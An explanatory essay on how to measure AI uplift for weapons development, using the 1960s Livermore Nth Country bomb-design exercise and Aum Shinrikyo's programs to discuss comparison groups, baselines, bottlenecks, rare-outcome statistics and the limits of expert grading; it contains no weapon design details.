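# What the Livermore bomb-design exercise and failed terrorist weapons programs teach about measuring AI uplift

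## What is AI uplift, and why look to old weapons programs to measure it?

AI uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. The term comes up most often in debates about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, where the worry is that a chatbot might help an amateur do work that used to require a trained specialist. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with advice from more than 100 experts.

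Saying that uplift "could not be ruled out" does not measure it. A direct measurement would require having people try to build a weapon, some with AI and some without, and nobody is allowed to run that study. Past weapons programs offer useful but limited evidence. They did not involve AI, but real people carried them out, sometimes over years, and the outcomes of some are publicly known.

### Two groups of people and a subtraction

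Suppose a model correctly answers 90 of 100 exam questions about bicycle repair. A researcher then recruits 200 adults who have never repaired a bicycle, gives each a buckled wheel and randomly splits them into two equal groups. One group may use the internet but no AI, and 40 of its 100 members straighten the wheel. The other group may use the internet and the model, and 46 succeed. Uplift is the difference, 6 percentage points, which nobody could have worked out from the exam score. A weaker model with plainer instructions might have added 15 points. If good repair videos had already let 95 people in the internet-only group succeed, no model could have added more than 5 points, however well it did on the exam.

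Real studies show the same gap. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave beginners in a laboratory models that score well on biology tests, but the beginners did not complete the work significantly more often with them. One explanation the researchers offer is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask next or notice when an answer is wrong.

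Not everyone uses the word "uplift" for this comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such studies, lists the conflicting usages. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI Safety Institute used it to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and meant by it the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no people. The word also implies a gain, but uplift in the sense of a comparison can be zero or negative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term a misnomer because some studies find that people do no better with AI.

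The proposed standard includes a template for claims about uplift, which is a good way to prevent vague ones. Anyone making a claim should state the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the comparison, the period, and the size of the effect with its confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data). For the wheel example, the claim would be: "Among adults new to bicycle repair, an afternoon with the model raised the share who straightened a wheel by 6 percentage points compared with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +20." Because that interval includes zero, we can't tell from this imaginary trial of 200 people whether the model helped.

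### When success is rare

If p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ is the rate without it, the two common measures of uplift are the difference, p₁ − p₀, and the ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀. For the wheels, the difference is 6 percentage points and the ratio is 1.15.

Medical researchers have been choosing between these measures for decades. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for one type of medical trial, recommends reporting both. Ratios tend to vary less between populations, but a ratio alone exaggerates an effect when the outcome is rare. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives the example of a hypothetical subsidy that raises the uptake of malaria testing from 0.01% to 0.02%. The ratio is 2, but the difference is only 0.01 percentage points. A health ministry that saw only the ratio might pay for a scheme that barely increases testing. Even so, past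 reviews found that only 8% to 20% of trials reported both measures, according to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*.

With weapons, the difference in success rates can also mislead. An increase of a hundredth of a percentage point is negligible when the gain is a few more malaria tests, but it may not be when success means mass casualties. How much it matters depends on how many people try, which no trial measures. On average, it adds a hundredth of a success across 100 attempts and one success across 10,000.

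Estimates are also imprecise when few people succeed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it finished the core sequence of tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) advise choosing a task that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete, because a task that everyone completes leaves no room for improvement. The advice is sound, but it makes it more likely that nobody in the comparison group will succeed, in which case the ratio can't be calculated because its denominator is zero. An observed zero also doesn't prove that the true rate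 is zero. If each person had a 3% chance of success, a group of 100 would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

### Compared with what, and for whom?

The baseline is what the comparison group may use, usually the internet without AI. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies, and heard that some comparison groups had only basic search while others could consult human experts. The measured uplift of the same model would differ greatly between these baselines. An internet without AI is also becoming artificial, and Hong and colleagues had to create one with firewalls that blocked even the AI summaries on search pages. But if researchers update the baseline as everyday tools change, they face what one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model looks like a small step over tools that already contain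 AI while the total improvement over unaided work keeps growing.

A threat model is a stated assumption about who the actor is, what they want and what skills and resources they have. Without one, nobody can say what counts as success. Romero-Severson and colleagues give the example of a study about a lone, unsophisticated actor in which participants need expensive software or high-end computers. Such a study would not measure the lone actor's uplift. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect uplift to vary with the actor. A person working alone mainly gains information and still has to do the physical work. An organised group can pool skills and equipment, and so turn information into capacity. A state starts from such a high level that its relative gain may be small, though even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute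 terms. Researchers cannot recruit any of these actors, so they recruit students and professionals, whose motives are different.

A bottleneck is a stage or condition that stops most attempts from going further. Evaluators need to know where it is to judge how much an AI system helps. Suppose that building a bicycle from parts has three stages, and that of the novices who reach each stage, 90% choose the right parts, 80% assemble the frame and 5% build the wheels. Then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 3.6%, end up with a bicycle. An AI system that only made the choice of parts foolproof would raise that to 4%, while one that only made wheel-building foolproof would raise it to 72%. An evaluator who tested only the choice of parts could give the first system a perfect score even though it barely changes how many novices succeed.

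The bottleneck may be something other than knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite some experts who say the remaining obstacles for novices are getting equipment and regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. For nuclear weapons, the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier. For biology, Romero-Severson and colleagues emphasize skill. They use "real uplift" only for a gain in what an untrained person can do in the lab. That gain may require tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually learn through practice or from colleagues.

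### Why nobody runs the direct test

The decisive study would be simple to design. Researchers would give one group of strangers an AI system, withhold it from another, and see who made a weapon. Bengio and colleagues explain why this does not happen. Researchers who studied AI help with weapons development, or published the results, could inadvertently break national security laws, or the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaties by which states have renounced those weapons. The results could also be an information hazard, meaning information that may do harm when shared. A paper that explained exactly how AI got beginners past a difficulty would also show someone trying to make a weapon how to get past it. For nuclear weapons, the legal obstacle arises even earlier. The physicists in the Livermore exercise worked from public sources, but the National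 Security Archive notes that under American law any weapons design information they created was "born classified", or secret from the moment they created it.

Much of this work would be too dangerous to do even if it were legal. Uplift studies need inexperienced people, who make mistakes. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore require that the ingredients be harmless and that no probable error in the procedure produce anything hazardous.

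Researchers often fall back on what Bengio and colleagues call "benign proxy tasks". These are harmless tasks, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria, that require skills similar to those needed for a harmful task. The more closely the proxy resembles the harmful task, the more useful the result. One cybersecurity practitioner asked Paskov and colleagues who would care about the uplift if the task was not realistic. Another practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on routes the study did not cover. Proxy tasks also tend to skip the early steps. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory, so their trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a place to use them.

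The other fallback is to have participants write a plan, with or without AI, and have an expert or another AI model give it a feasibility grade, a score for how likely the plan is to work. Chan and colleagues summarise a RAND exercise of roughly this kind on attack plans. A feasibility grade is a forecast, and in these studies there is no ground truth, meaning an outcome observed in the world, to check it against. This matters because, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns, AI can raise scores through fluent or wordy text alone. A study will record uplift where there is none if graders mistake fluency for feasibility, and it may miss real uplift if they overlook a dull but workable plan.

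Secrecy widens the gap. Developers and evaluators withhold some results entirely. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely ever to be published. Governments classify much of the data on how states use AI. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the biological and chemical risk.

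### What the old programs add

From May 1964 to April 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's site in Livermore, California, had three physicists with new doctorates try to design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The laboratory considered the exercise a success, although nobody built the device.

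Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement that tried in the early 1990s to make biological and chemical weapons. Its biological attacks failed, but its release of the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

No trial can recruit people like Aum's members, who wanted the weapons and had to find their own money, premises and supplies. The Livermore physicists also had much more time, about three years, compared with eight weeks in the trial by Hong and colleagues and about three days for the Los Alamos task. Aum's attacks also provide ground truth, because we can check whether they hurt people. Livermore is weaker on this point because the bomb was never built, so the verdict on it is itself a feasibility grade.

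But none of these people had AI, so their history is evidence only about p₀. It can show how far determined people got without AI and which bottlenecks stopped them, but it can't be used to calculate p₁ − p₀. Even for p₀ the evidence is dated, because the internet has since replaced the technical library that served as the baseline in 1964.

No one set up a comparison group either. Livermore did not run a second team with different sources, and Aum did not repeat its projects with better-trained staff, so explanations of their results depend on how people interpret the record. There are also very few cases, and a short run of failures can happen even if the work is much easier than it looks. If every program had a 20% chance of success, three in a row would all fail about half the time. The known cases are not a random sample, because programs become public when someone uses the weapon or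 gets caught, or when an archive obtains the file.

Department of Energy reviewers deleted the major conclusions, technical appendices and bibliography from the Livermore summary report that the National Security Archive obtained. Without the bibliography, outsiders cannot check exactly what the physicists read, which was the baseline for the whole exercise.

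## How was the Livermore exercise run, and what did it leave out?

The exercise was officially called the Nth Country Experiment. In the 1950s, American intelligence analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to build nuclear weapons. After France tested a bomb in early 1960, they turned their attention to an unknown "Nth" country, as the National Security Archive recounts. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

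People knew roughly what the existing nuclear powers had needed to design a bomb, but not the minimum needed. After the war, many believed the bomb had a secret that someone could carry abroad on a few sheets of paper. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer who helped run the experiment, thought most technical people would disagree, because understanding is harder to pass on than a blueprint. He gave this background in a briefing published in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969).

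The laboratory split the technical problem into making the nuclear material and designing the weapon, and studied only the design. According to *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons and limited to unclassified sources, could produce a "credible" design.

The State Department understood the exercise's purpose a little differently. In *Briefing on Nth Country Study* (Fulton, 1967), a memo inviting colleagues to hear the results, the official Robert Fulton wrote that the project had asked whether a country developing nuclear weapons would get substantial help from the open literature. This is a question about uplift, but from published material rather than AI. The Livermore exercise could not answer it because it had only one team.

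Civilian scientists managed the experiment at Livermore, which belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. It is still unclear why they decided to run it. Popular accounts often get the sponsor wrong. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) names the Pentagon. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) had already corrected a newspaper that called the experiment a US Army project.

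Most of what outsiders know comes from three documents that the National Security Archive posted on January 23, 2025. They are the 1967 summary report, which the Energy Department had partly declassified in 1995, Fulton's memo, and the 1969 "postshot" report, which covers the briefings that two of the physicists gave to government agencies. The postshot report lists 97 numbered questions, but censors removed many of them and most of the answers. The Archive has appealed, arguing that the department may have withheld details it had already released in the summary report.

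### What the three physicists knew

David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden all received their doctorates in 1964. Dobson had worked in experimental atomic physics at Berkeley, Pipkorn in solid-state physics at Illinois, and Selden on liquid helium at Wisconsin. Dobson and Pipkorn came to Livermore as postdoctoral researchers and agreed to give half their time to the experiment. Selden, an Army officer assigned to the laboratory as a research associate, joined them in March 1965.

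Dobson and Selden knew some nuclear physics before the exercise, as they explained in an appendix to the summary report. The summary line of Stober's *No Experience Necessary* (2003), a magazine article based on interviews with the participants, nevertheless describes them as having "no nuclear knowledge". Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics but had taught himself a good deal of it for his thesis. He understood fission in outline and had seen an exhibit that imitated a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls. Selden had taken a one-semester course in experimental nuclear physics from a professor who had worked at Los Alamos during the war and spent part of one class reminiscing about it. The Army had also given Selden a three-hour presentation on the effects of nuclear weapons, without technical details of the weapons. Neither man had ever thought seriously about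 how to design one. The only information on Pipkorn's background is Selden's report that he had no directly related experience.

Selden's job interview suggests that the laboratory wanted people who knew little nuclear physics. He was aware of how little he knew and tried to recall everything he could, so he was puzzled that the interviewer did not seem to mind. He understood why only when he arrived at Livermore and heard about the experiment.

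In these accounts, Dobson and Selden mention events of September 1966, so they were recalling what they had known more than two years earlier, after reading about bomb physics for most of that time. A test in May 1964 would have been better evidence. But the general picture is plausible. They were beginners at weapon design but highly trained in physics, so an uplift study would not normally count them as novices.

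They also knew that a bomb could be built, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos had not known. The three men listed this among their advantages in the summary report that Frank edited, along with two decades of publications since 1945. They wrote that Los Alamos had more people, more experience and stronger motivation.

### Three years, part-time

The laboratory planned for one year, the length of the postdoctoral appointments. The experiment lasted almost three.

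| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1964 | The laboratory writes the ground rules |
| May 1964 | Dobson and Pipkorn begin |
| March 1965 | Selden joins |
| December 1965 | The team has its first complete design |
| April 1966 | It produces the first version of a final design |
| September 1966 | It submits that design as final |
| December 1966 | It submits the full draft of its report |
| April 1967 | The laboratory "tests" the design hypothetically and ends the experiment |

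The exercise took less work than its length suggests because the team worked part-time for much of it. By the team's own accounting, Dobson gave a quarter of his time and Pipkorn half from May 1964 to December 1965, and Selden worked full-time for the last six months of that period. During 1966, Dobson worked half-time and Selden full-time. The total is about 1.6 person-years for the first period and 1.5 for the second, which matches the official figure of three.

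It is less certain how much of the three person-years went into design. The team estimated that writing its main report took half a person-year. In the later briefing, Frank said that almost half of the total had gone into the final report and other documentation. Perhaps he was also counting notebooks and written requests, but neither document explains the difference. Depending on which figure is right, the design took between one and a half and two and a half person-years. The writing can't be fully separated from the design work, because the team found that writing the report improved its understanding of the physics.

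### The operating rules

A memo set out the rules at the start, and the 1969 briefing gave reasons for some of them. Each rule excluded one influence from the experiment, and most also excluded something a real weapons program would have had to deal with or could have used.

The physicists could use any unclassified information they could find, but nothing classified, and had to be able to identify every source. The laboratory searched the literature for them on subjects they listed. Restricting them to open sources isolated the contribution of public knowledge, but it also excluded spies, foreign advisers and defectors, all of whom a government might use.

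The rule was hard to enforce because the team's own work was "born classified" and had to be done inside a weapons laboratory. Dobson and Selden kept a log of possible leaks, which lists the buildings they had entered, the open days they had attended and remarks they had overheard. When a colleague began to tell Dobson what had surprised him about nuclear weapons, Dobson cut him off and left. Selden once heard a discussion starting in the next office, walked out, and later asked the colleague to warn him next time. They never asked about a paperweight on someone's desk, but admitted that they speculated about what it was because they had seen it at Livermore.

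Dobson observed in the log that none of these remarks would have counted as a leak if they had come from someone who knew nothing about weapons. They were informative only because the speakers knew the answers. AI trials can have a similar problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists "contamination", in which people in the comparison group use AI when they are not supposed to, among the threats to a trial. Livermore's log is a good early example of monitoring for this kind of problem, although the people who kept the log were the people it was meant to check.

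The team had a single contact for security, A. J. Hudgins, and put all technical questions to an overseeing committee in writing. Frank explained that the written format was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". It also left a complete record of what the laboratory had told the team.

The rule prevented the designers from talking with colleagues. In the preface to the summary report, Frank wrote that they had missed the vital feedback that comes from explaining and defending work before a larger group of equally talented people with different backgrounds. A government program would have had such a group, so the rule made the task harder than the real one. It also shut out most of the tacit knowledge that colleagues pass on in person.

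The committee stood in for the support groups that a real country would have. If the physicists wanted a calculation or an experiment, they wrote a request that stated the problem and its conditions. Laboratory staff then did the work using only techniques from the open literature, and never volunteered anything beyond what was asked. The physicists received the results of calculations but not the computer codes.

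The staff could give the team only what it asked for. Frank compared them to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way. The laboratory accepted that this rule might hinder the work and was unlike the situation in a real country, but it isolated the physicists' own judgment about what they needed to find out. They later said that coming up with the right questions had been a major part of the problem. Hong and colleagues suspected that their beginners had the same difficulty.

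But the arrangement also made the work much easier, because senior staff at one of the world's leading weapons laboratories filled the requests, under rules that called for the best possible response in good time. A small country would have to find, pay and organize such people, and some of their work would be late or wrong, but the experiment did not test these difficulties.

The designers' goal was an explosive with a "militarily significant" yield, but nobody gave them a number. When someone at a briefing asked whether the term had ever been defined for them, they could only quote the original proposal, which described a weapon that, built in small numbers, would give a small nation a significant effect on its foreign relations.

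This kept the laboratory from steering the design through its specifications, but it also left the exercise without a pass mark fixed in advance, and "credible" was no more exact. The wording does make clear that the imagined actor was a government with a foreign policy. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the study was about proliferation, not terrorism. Later writers who cite it as evidence about terrorists are applying it to a different kind of actor.

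The team was to assume that any material could be fabricated in any shape. According to the memo, this assumption was meant to remove fabrication and procurement from the experiment.

This is the largest omission. It let the laboratory study design alone, without spending years on a factory, but it excluded nearly all the physical work. The experiment used three physicists, two of them part-time. In an appendix to the summary report, Livermore's staff estimated that a small plant to make the weapons would need about 400 operating and technical employees. Several hundred more people would have to run the facilities that made the nuclear material.

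Because the exercise assumed the team already had every material, it also could not compare the difficulty of getting material with the difficulty of designing a bomb. Nautilus nevertheless concludes that the three men showed the limiting factor to be access to nuclear material, not scientific know-how. There are good reasons to think that material is the main barrier, but they come from other evidence.

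### What slowed the work

In the summary report, the designers described their first year and a half of work as informal and lacking continuity. They mostly worked separately, duplicated some of each other's efforts, and worked hardest when the committee wanted to see their notebooks. Continuity improved in 1966, when they worked together.

Putting everything in writing slowed the work. The young physicists spent a great deal of time wording requests and interpreting the answers, and misunderstandings still happened. Senior members of the laboratory where they hoped to have careers, or at least a good reputation, read the requests. At first the team was "reluctant to appear more foolish than necessary", so they put off some requests and never made others.

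A real program might have the same problem, since junior scientists tend to dislike looking foolish in front of senior ones. People may be less embarrassed to ask a chatbot. A chatbot might therefore provide uplift that a test of its knowledge would miss, though the only evidence for this from Livermore is an anecdote.

The team also kept misjudging how long the work would take. In the autumn of 1965 they thought a few more calculations would let them submit a final design in "a month or two", but they submitted it about a year later. They had not realized that the calculations would lead them to a different level of understanding, and wrote that if they had known how long it would take, they would have submitted the sort of design they already had. To finish sooner, they also decided against making at least one request, then spent considerably longer convincing themselves that their own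 estimates were good enough.

They could make these choices because the rules let them decide when they were finished. They also assumed that a test would end the experiment, with no chance to correct the design, so they wanted to be sure of it. Submitting a final design on paper was in this sense harder than working in a real program, where, they noted, they would have learned from construction and test preparation and could have made changes along the way.

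Early on, the participants chose the harder of two general approaches, partly because the challenge appealed to them. They later judged that the other approach would have led to a final design much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, the Livermore physicists who reviewed the result, called this a logical choice for a scientist but thought a government might care more about quick results.

The three years the exercise took are a poor measure of how hard the task was. A team with a deadline might have stopped in December 1965 with its first complete design, and one that worked full-time and could talk to colleagues might have reached the final design earlier. A team without Livermore's staff might have taken longer or given up. An uplift study that uses time as an outcome needs to define in advance what counts as finished, and someone other than the participants has to decide when they have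 reached that point.

### Could any three physicists have done it?

Someone asked Livermore this question during the briefings, and Frank in effect answered no. The laboratory hired physicists selectively and was even stricter with postdoctoral researchers, whom it expected to have shown that they could do independent research. According to the National Security Archive, he placed the three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs.

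Frank gave no test scores or ranking in the text the government has released, and he worked for the laboratory whose hiring he was praising. Still, he had little reason to play down a result his laboratory was presenting as a success, and the strict hiring is easy to believe. His answer also fits the original question, which was about "a few capable physicists".

The top quartile of new physics PhDs is large enough that a government could probably find three people of that standard if it had a reasonable university system or sent students abroad. The requirement is much harder to meet for a small group without a state behind it. Nautilus leaves this requirement out when it concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a bomb.

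### One team and no comparison

Livermore called its project an experiment, but it did not meet the standards for one even in 1964. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963), which became a standard guide for social scientists, lists the "one-shot case study" among its "pre-experimental" designs. In such a study, researchers give one group a treatment and observe it once afterwards, which is close to what Livermore did.

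Campbell and Stanley distinguish an experiment's internal validity, whether the treatment made a difference in this particular case, from its external validity, which other people and settings the result applies to. The Livermore exercise is weak on both. If the design was good, the reason may be the open literature, the physicists' ability, or the staff who ran their calculations. The result also comes from three selected Americans working in a weapons laboratory, who may not resemble the scientists of an unnamed small country.

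The laboratory did not need a comparison group to answer its own question, which was whether such a team could do the job without secret information. One success, if this was one, is enough to show that it is possible. A comparison is needed to determine how much the literature helped, the question raised in Fulton's memo, or how often such teams would succeed.

The result from one team provides almost no evidence of how often similar teams would succeed. If the design would have worked, and the three men were a random draw from all similar teams, the observed success rate is 1 out of 1, but the standard exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even if only one team in 40 could design a working bomb, Livermore would have had a 2.5% chance of picking one that could.

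*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating claims, which also shows what the Livermore exercise left out. The participants were three recent physics PhDs from the top quartile, and their task was to design a bomb on paper, with fabrication assumed. They had access to the open literature, computing and expert staff, and worked part-time for about three years. The template also requires a comparison and an effect size, and the exercise provides neither. The paper treats a claim that does not fit the template as a typical sign that someone is concluding too much.

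The experiment also covered only part of the work of building a weapon. Chan and colleagues, writing about biological risks, recommend that evaluators separately measure finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Livermore's team did the first two and some troubleshooting on paper. It did no physical work on a weapon, so it never had to recover when something broke.

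How much the expert staff contributed is the hardest part of the exercise to judge from outside. The result of a routine calculation would tell the team little beyond the number it asked for. But a carefully worded answer from someone who knows how bombs work could help a great deal, even if every fact in it came from a public source. In October 1967 Livermore collected the questions and answers between the physicists and the committee in a separate classified volume. That record would show how much the staff helped, but it is not among the documents the Archive posted in 2025.

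## Did the Livermore design work, and who could tell?

No one built the Livermore device, so the design was never tested. The laboratory's staff judged from the plans that it would work. They were probably right, because they could compare the design with weapons that had exploded. But the government has never released the evidence, and outsiders still don't know how large an explosion the laboratory expected.

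### A test without an explosion

The exercise ended in April 1967 with what the laboratory called a hypothetical test. The physicists had described the measurements they would want before and during an explosion. Livermore's test group then told them to assume the explosion had taken place, and gave them results. The postshot report by Dobson and colleagues mentions a "traditional" last-minute change to the predicted yield, the energy the device would release. It also mentions a small party on April 10, for which the committee baked a cake that read "Welcome to the Club". The party celebrated "N = 6", meaning a sixth nuclear power after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

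Nobody set off a bomb, so the results can only have come from calculation and judgment. The hypothetical test was therefore an assessment of the design by people who knew far more about bombs than the three physicists did. Censors removed the results from the public documents.

### Five verdicts, several questions

People connected with the exercise described its outcome in at least five ways.

| Who | When | Verdict | Basis |
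|---|---|---|---|
| The designers | December 1966 | "Credible without a test" | Their own calculations |
| Eby and Germain, Livermore reviewers | March 1967 | Confidence in the expected yield is "unwarranted" | Livermore's design calculations |
| Fulton, State Department | 1967 | "Workable" | A briefing |
| Frank, to official audiences | 1968 | "Successful" | Withheld |
| Frank, as Dobson recalled in 2003 | After the last briefing | "On the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima" | Withheld |

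Eby and Germain seem to contradict the others because they were answering a narrower question. In their critique, printed in Frank's summary report, they wrote that Livermore's detailed calculations did not match two of the team's numbers. The released text does not show which numbers or how large the differences were. They called confidence in the expected yield "unwarranted". A device can explode with great force and still miss its designers' prediction, so the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History goes too far when it concludes that the reviewers had little confidence in the experiment's success.

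It is also unclear which version of the design Eby and Germain reviewed. According to a note in the critique, part of it dealt with an earlier version of the final design, and the physicists made their last corrections in March 1967. They might have written a different critique of the version the laboratory "tested" in April.

Whether the Livermore design was good enough depends on the minimum yield required, which the laboratory left vague. Suppose some amateurs design a sailing boat and predict that it will do 8 knots, but an experienced boatbuilder checks the plans and expects anything from 3 to 9. The amateurs' confidence in 8 knots is unwarranted, but their plans are still good enough if the boat needs only 2 knots to cross a bay before dark. If it needs 6, nobody can say yet whether they are. The laboratory should have chosen a minimum yield before the work began, and kept it from the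 designers if it did not want to steer them. The reviewers could then have said how likely the design was to exceed it.

Frank's remembered comparison with Hiroshima is nearly as imprecise. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. By one common convention, a yield of "the same order of magnitude" could be anywhere from about 5 to almost 50 kilotons.

### How much the designers' confidence is worth

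The designers' own verdict deserves the least weight. They felt that the design they submitted "had to work", and they could choose when to stop, so they would have submitted a design only once they were confident in it, whether or not it was sound.

The designers were cautious about what they could do without testing. They wrote that they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, without it. They added that further study might change their minds, since they had once been in a similar position with the simpler fission bomb. They also thought China might test a thermonuclear device within about a year, which it did in June 1967, but no event could show whether they were right about their own design.

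Livermore handled the assessment of the design well. It asked physicists outside the team to critique the design using the laboratory's own calculations, and it printed their doubts in the same volume. Without that critique, the only technical verdict from the time that outsiders could read would be the designers' own. Any study that asks people to write plans should likewise record the writers' confidence separately from the assessors' grade. Comparing the two is useful because someone who is very confident in a bad plan will behave differently from someone who knows the plan is bad.

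The reviewers at Livermore were not fully separate from the physicists, though. The reviewers' own laboratory had hired the physicists, overseen their work and supplied many of their calculations.

### What the 2025 documents changed

For a long time, the public evidence that the design worked came mostly from participants' memories. When Burr posted the summary report in 2003, he had to rely on press interviews with the participants to say that the experiment had succeeded. According to the museum, Dobson and Selden judged the design by the reactions at their briefings, where civilian officials looked stunned and scientists did not look surprised. Those reactions are poor evidence, since a design that would fail could also stun an official.

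Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argued in 2012 that none of this showed the design would have worked. He found nothing in the released text of the summary report to suggest that anyone except the physicists expected it to work as planned, and he read what remained of Eby and Germain's critique as leaning towards doubt. He wrote that nobody could be sure the design was a flop, but that there was "no evidence that it was a success". He therefore considered it unwarranted, and perhaps misleading, to cite the exercise as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. He guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, because he doubted that three new physicists had enough of the necessary skills.

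Wellerstein was right to object given the documents he had, but the postshot report, which the National Security Archive published in 2025, supplies some of the evidence he found missing. In it, Frank introduces the briefing by telling officials that the experiment used only unclassified sources and was successful, and that these two facts are unclassified. Selden then says that he and Dobson will describe how they designed "a credible nuclear explosive with a militarily significant yield". The places where they gave this briefing included Los Alamos, where weapons designers were well placed to object. We don't know whether any did, but the laboratory clearly considered the exercise a success and said so to people who understood the subject.

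Frank added that almost any further detail was secret, so the report gives the official verdict without the reasoning behind it. It also doesn't show whether Wellerstein's guess about the yield was right. He took "militarily significant" to mean a dozen kilotons or so. If the laboratory used the same standard, his guess was too low, but if it would have accepted a few kilotons, his guess and the verdict could both be correct.

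The postshot report also casts doubt on the best-known story about the exercise. In the Archive's account, which draws on the 2003 interviews, Dobson and Selden learned whether their design could work only after their final briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". But the report says the laboratory gave them the test results in April 1967, more than a year earlier, and they presented the briefing that Frank introduced by calling the experiment successful. Perhaps Frank only added the comparison with Hiroshima afterwards, or perhaps Dobson misremembered the order of events after 35 years. The 1968 statement is better evidence than the anecdote.

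Claims that the design would work have grown more confident over time. The designers called their work "credible" in 1966, and Fulton called it "workable" a year later. The summary line of Stober's 2003 article called it a "working atom bomb," and by 2026 Nautilus treated its success as settled. None of these writers cited a new assessment of the design. Their accounts all depend on the judgment of one laboratory, so they are not separate confirmations.

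### Why Livermore could grade at all

That judgment deserves weight because Livermore had often made predictions about nuclear weapons and then checked them against test explosions. Two decades later, three of the laboratory's managers, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), called weapon design "largely an empirical science" in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*. Computer programs simplify the physics and leave some of it out, so the laboratory tried to "normalize" its calculations by adjusting them to fit measurements from past experiments.

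The same method would work for bicycles. Suppose a program calculates how far a bicycle will coast down a test track, and in 30 past runs its answers were on average 20% too high. After the engineers correct for this, the remaining errors are mostly within 10%. When the program gives 120 metres for a new bicycle, they can predict 100 metres, give or take 10. Without the past runs, they would have neither the correction nor the margin of error, so they would predict 120 metres without knowing how wrong that might be.

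Miller and colleagues write that Livermore's first predictions for new weapons were usually good because the designers had long experience of tests or worked under senior colleagues who did, and because most new designs stayed close to established technology and had generous safety margins. The three physicists had no test experience, but their reviewers worked at a laboratory with plenty of it. The physicists' design may also have been fairly conservative. Dobson later said they "weren't trying to get fancy and optimize", and Wellerstein thinks they basically tried to replicate an early American bomb.

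This resemblance matters because calibration applies best to things like those already tested. Zimmerman and Dorn, in *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, think the United States could use data from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests to introduce new weapons without further tests, but only if the weapons used concepts similar to those that had already worked. If Wellerstein is right about the resemblance, the physicists' design was the kind that Livermore could judge best. But the laboratory had mostly tested the work of professionals, so its past tests would be less helpful if a beginner made a mistake that no professional would.

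Even calibrated experts can badly mispredict a bomb's yield. In 1954, the American thermonuclear test Bravo released 15,000 kilotons when its designers had expected about 6,000, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. Miller and colleagues describe two later warheads whose measured yields were lower than experienced designers had predicted. The laboratory could not explain the shortfalls, even in retrospect.

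Miller and colleagues were trying to persuade Congress not to restrict testing, so they had a reason to emphasize such surprises. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, publicly disagreed with them. *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, an Institute for Advanced Study essay by an anthropologist who studied the laboratory, recounts his argument that experienced designers could keep existing weapons reliable by remanufacturing them as they aged. But the two sides disagreed about how many more tests the country needed to maintain weapons it had already tested, and both relied on people who had developed their judgment through real explosions.

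### What a grader without tests can claim

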